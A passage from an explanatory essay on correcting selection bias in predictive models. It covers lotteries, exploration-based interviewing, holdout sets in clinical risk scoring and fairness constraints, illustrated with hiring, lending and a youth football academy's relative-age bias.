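Its weakness is noise. One more success among the 30 would raise the estimate from 24% to 27%, and the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way. Halving that margin takes about four times as many lottery places. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, point out that this noise makes successive models unstable, so the same person can get different decisions at different times. Their method also learns from the features of rejected people, which makes it less dependent on the weights.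 It was more stable in their tests, but it assumes that true merit has the same distribution in every group.

The lottery also lowers the average talent of those selected. In the academy example, giving 5% of the 2,255 places to random rejected applicants would lower the intake's mean talent from 1.65 to about 1.58, a bigger loss than the 0.05 caused by the coach's bias. Limiting the lottery to children who scored between 1.0 and 1.5 would keep the mean at about 1.63 and still include every younger child whom the bias had wrongly excluded.

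Such costs can be worth paying early on. Suppose a lender needs 80% of loans repaid to break even, and a new group's repayment rate is equally likely to be 95% or 55%. The average of 75% is below break-even, but 20 trial loans would almost certainly reveal which rate is right, at an expected loss of one loan's value. Half the time, the lender would gain a profitable group of customers. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) proved that the best policy in this kind of situation is lenient at first and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate.

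Deploying a policy in order to learn from it may be infeasible when the stakes are high, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) acknowledges. Valdrighi and colleagues offer a substitute that needs only a range for each rejected person's chance of a good outcome. Retraining then minimises an upper limit on the loss within those ranges. For a standard linear model, the possible error at each retraining is proportional to the share of people rejected times the average width of their ranges. In a lending simulation, the method came close to retraining with everyone's outcomes, but very wide ranges would offer little protection.

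None of the 13 kinds of remedy that the Dutch soccer project collected was a lottery, and no relative age trial has used one.

### Interviewing the uncertain applicants

A lottery treats all rejected applicants alike, although data on some would improve the model more than data on others. *Hiring as Exploration* tests a more selective approach on 88,666 applications to one company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Li and colleagues trained two models on applicants the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then simulated which of the 39,947 applicants from January 2018 to April 2019 each model would have chosen to interview.

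The first, an ordinary supervised model, picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second, an exploring model, used an *upper confidence bound*:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty.

The uncertainty is larger for applicants with unusual features, especially features that vary little in the training data. Roughly, an applicant with a predicted chance of 12% and an uncertainty of 8 points scores 27.7, ahead of one with 20% and 2 points, who scores 23.9. After every 100 applicants, the researchers added the available outcomes to the training data and retrained both models.

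| Who chose the interviewees | Hired after interview | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Women interviewees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Supervised model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the models picked. Li and colleagues used inverse-probability weights, but they had to estimate each applicant's chance of an interview because recruiters had not chosen interviewees at random. The method is valid only if recruiters didn't act on unrecorded information. That seems plausible here, since recruiters saw only online applications and never met the applicants. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people picked by strict recruiters did no better than those picked by lenient ones.

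The study suggests that the company could have interviewed far more Black and Hispanic applicants while nearly tripling its recruiters' success rate. It doesn't show that exploration improves hiring, because the supervised model had the higher estimated hiring rate. Neither model visibly improved over the 16 months. The exploring model learned faster only in a further simulation, in which the researchers made one group's quality rise steadily.

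A live trial could give different results. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre graduates for interviews and the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn from only those five. Both models were also trained to predict who would be hired, so they were learning the hiring team's preferences.

The exploration bonus rewards applicants for being unusual, whether or not past selection underrated them. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14% and the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, and without that shared label, Asian applicants' less common education and work histories made them look more distinctive. A similar academy model would probably favour younger children while they were scarce in its archive and stop once they were common, even if their scores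 still understated their talent.

### Keeping a group outside the model

Lotteries fill in missing outcomes, but they don't deal with outcomes that the model's own predictions have changed, such as deaths that a warning helped to prevent. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose a *holdout set*:

1. Shortly before each update, pick some patients at random and calculate no risk score for them.
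2. Let doctors treat them according to ordinary practice.
3. Train the new model only on these patients.
4. Use it for everyone else until the next update.

Retraining a model repeatedly until its predictions settle is a poor substitute for training it on a holdout set. In one example, a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it. Repeated retraining could settle on an estimate of 30%, which prompts a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. A model trained on the holdout set would estimate 50%, the risk without treatment.

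With N patients in total and n of them in the holdout set, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people. A small holdout set gives everyone else a poor model, while a large one leaves many patients without a score. For a model of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best size as 10,271 out of 400,000 pregnancies (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). They had to use synthetic data for part of the calculation.

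That is under 3% of patients, but small institutions would need a larger share. If a model's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, the best holdout size grows with the square root of N. Scaling the pre-eclampsia figure this way, an institution with 4,000 patients would hold out about 1,000 of them.

The method fails if what doctors learn from the scores changes how they treat the holdout patients. Hospitals can reduce this problem by giving the two groups different doctors. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace the holdout group, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

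Withholding a score that works can harm patients. Based on the trial of ECG warnings, keeping 1,000 similar patients outside the system would lead to about seven extra deaths. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that without a holdout set, the whole population gets worse predictions. They accept that this argument fails where it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, and they consider holdout sets easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay.

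They consider total harm, but the harm falls on the holdout patients while others receive most of the benefit. Using a holdout set is easiest to defend before anyone knows whether a score helps, when the set also serves as the control group of a trial. Where withholding the score would be wrong, an institution could use the method of Gao and colleagues and give everyone a slightly varied version of the model.

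An academy has an easier ethical problem, because its coaches could fill some places without the model and the number of places would stay the same. But those coaches may still prefer older boys. A holdout set protects the data from the model's influence but not from any human bias in ordinary practice.

The scout experiments on relative age had uninformed comparison groups, but only for a single set of rankings. The trial of birthday-banding in squash had no comparison group.

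### Equal rates for each group

A developer can also require a model to treat groups equally by some measure. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) is the classic analysis of when this makes a model more accurate. Suppose half the children in each of two age groups are good players, and the archive has lost a random half of the good younger players. For every 100 younger children originally in it, the archive now contains 25 good players and 50 others.

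A perfect rule would accept half of the older children in this archive but only a third of the younger ones, so requiring equal selection rates in the archive rules it out. *Equal opportunity*, which requires the model to accept the same share of good players from each group, allows the perfect rule. Blum and Stangl prove that training under equal opportunity finds the best rule if the groups have equal shares of good cases, the labels aren't too noisy and the disadvantaged group isn't too large. For example, if that group makes up at most a quarter of the population, the result holds even when the best rule is wrong about almost a third of cases. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and model.

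The proof also requires that good cases be lost from the archive or mislabeled at random. The academy's coach misses younger children systematically, by rejecting those just below the bar. If the target is the coach's decision, a model that copies it accepts all the "good" cases in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity and keeps the coach's bias. Equal selection rates are a better constraint here, applied to all the applicants and not just to the archive. This has the same effect as reserving half the places for each age group.

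Constraints can greatly reduce a model's performance in practice. When Li and colleagues made the supervised model's choices match the mix of applicants, its estimated hiring rate fell from 32% to about 10%. They attribute the drop to meeting the quota within every 100 applicants, which meant picking about one Black or Hispanic applicant each time, however strong the candidates were. This can explain only part of the drop, because the company interviewed about six people per 100 applicants. Even if it hired none of those chosen to meet the quota, the rate should have stayed near 26%. The limits on the other groups, or noise in the weighted estimate, must account for the rest.

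Birth-quarter quotas, the relative age version of this constraint, remain untested. Their effect on talent would depend on why the groups differ. Suppose the academy's scores were unbiased and older applicants really were more talented by 0.5 on average. The scores and selections would look the same as before, but equal selection rates would now lower mean talent from 2.00 to 1.95. Nobody could tell this case from the biased one using the coach's records alone. For birth dates there is outside evidence, since the advantage moves when the cut-off date does, but differences by sex, ethnic group or family background can't be tested this way.
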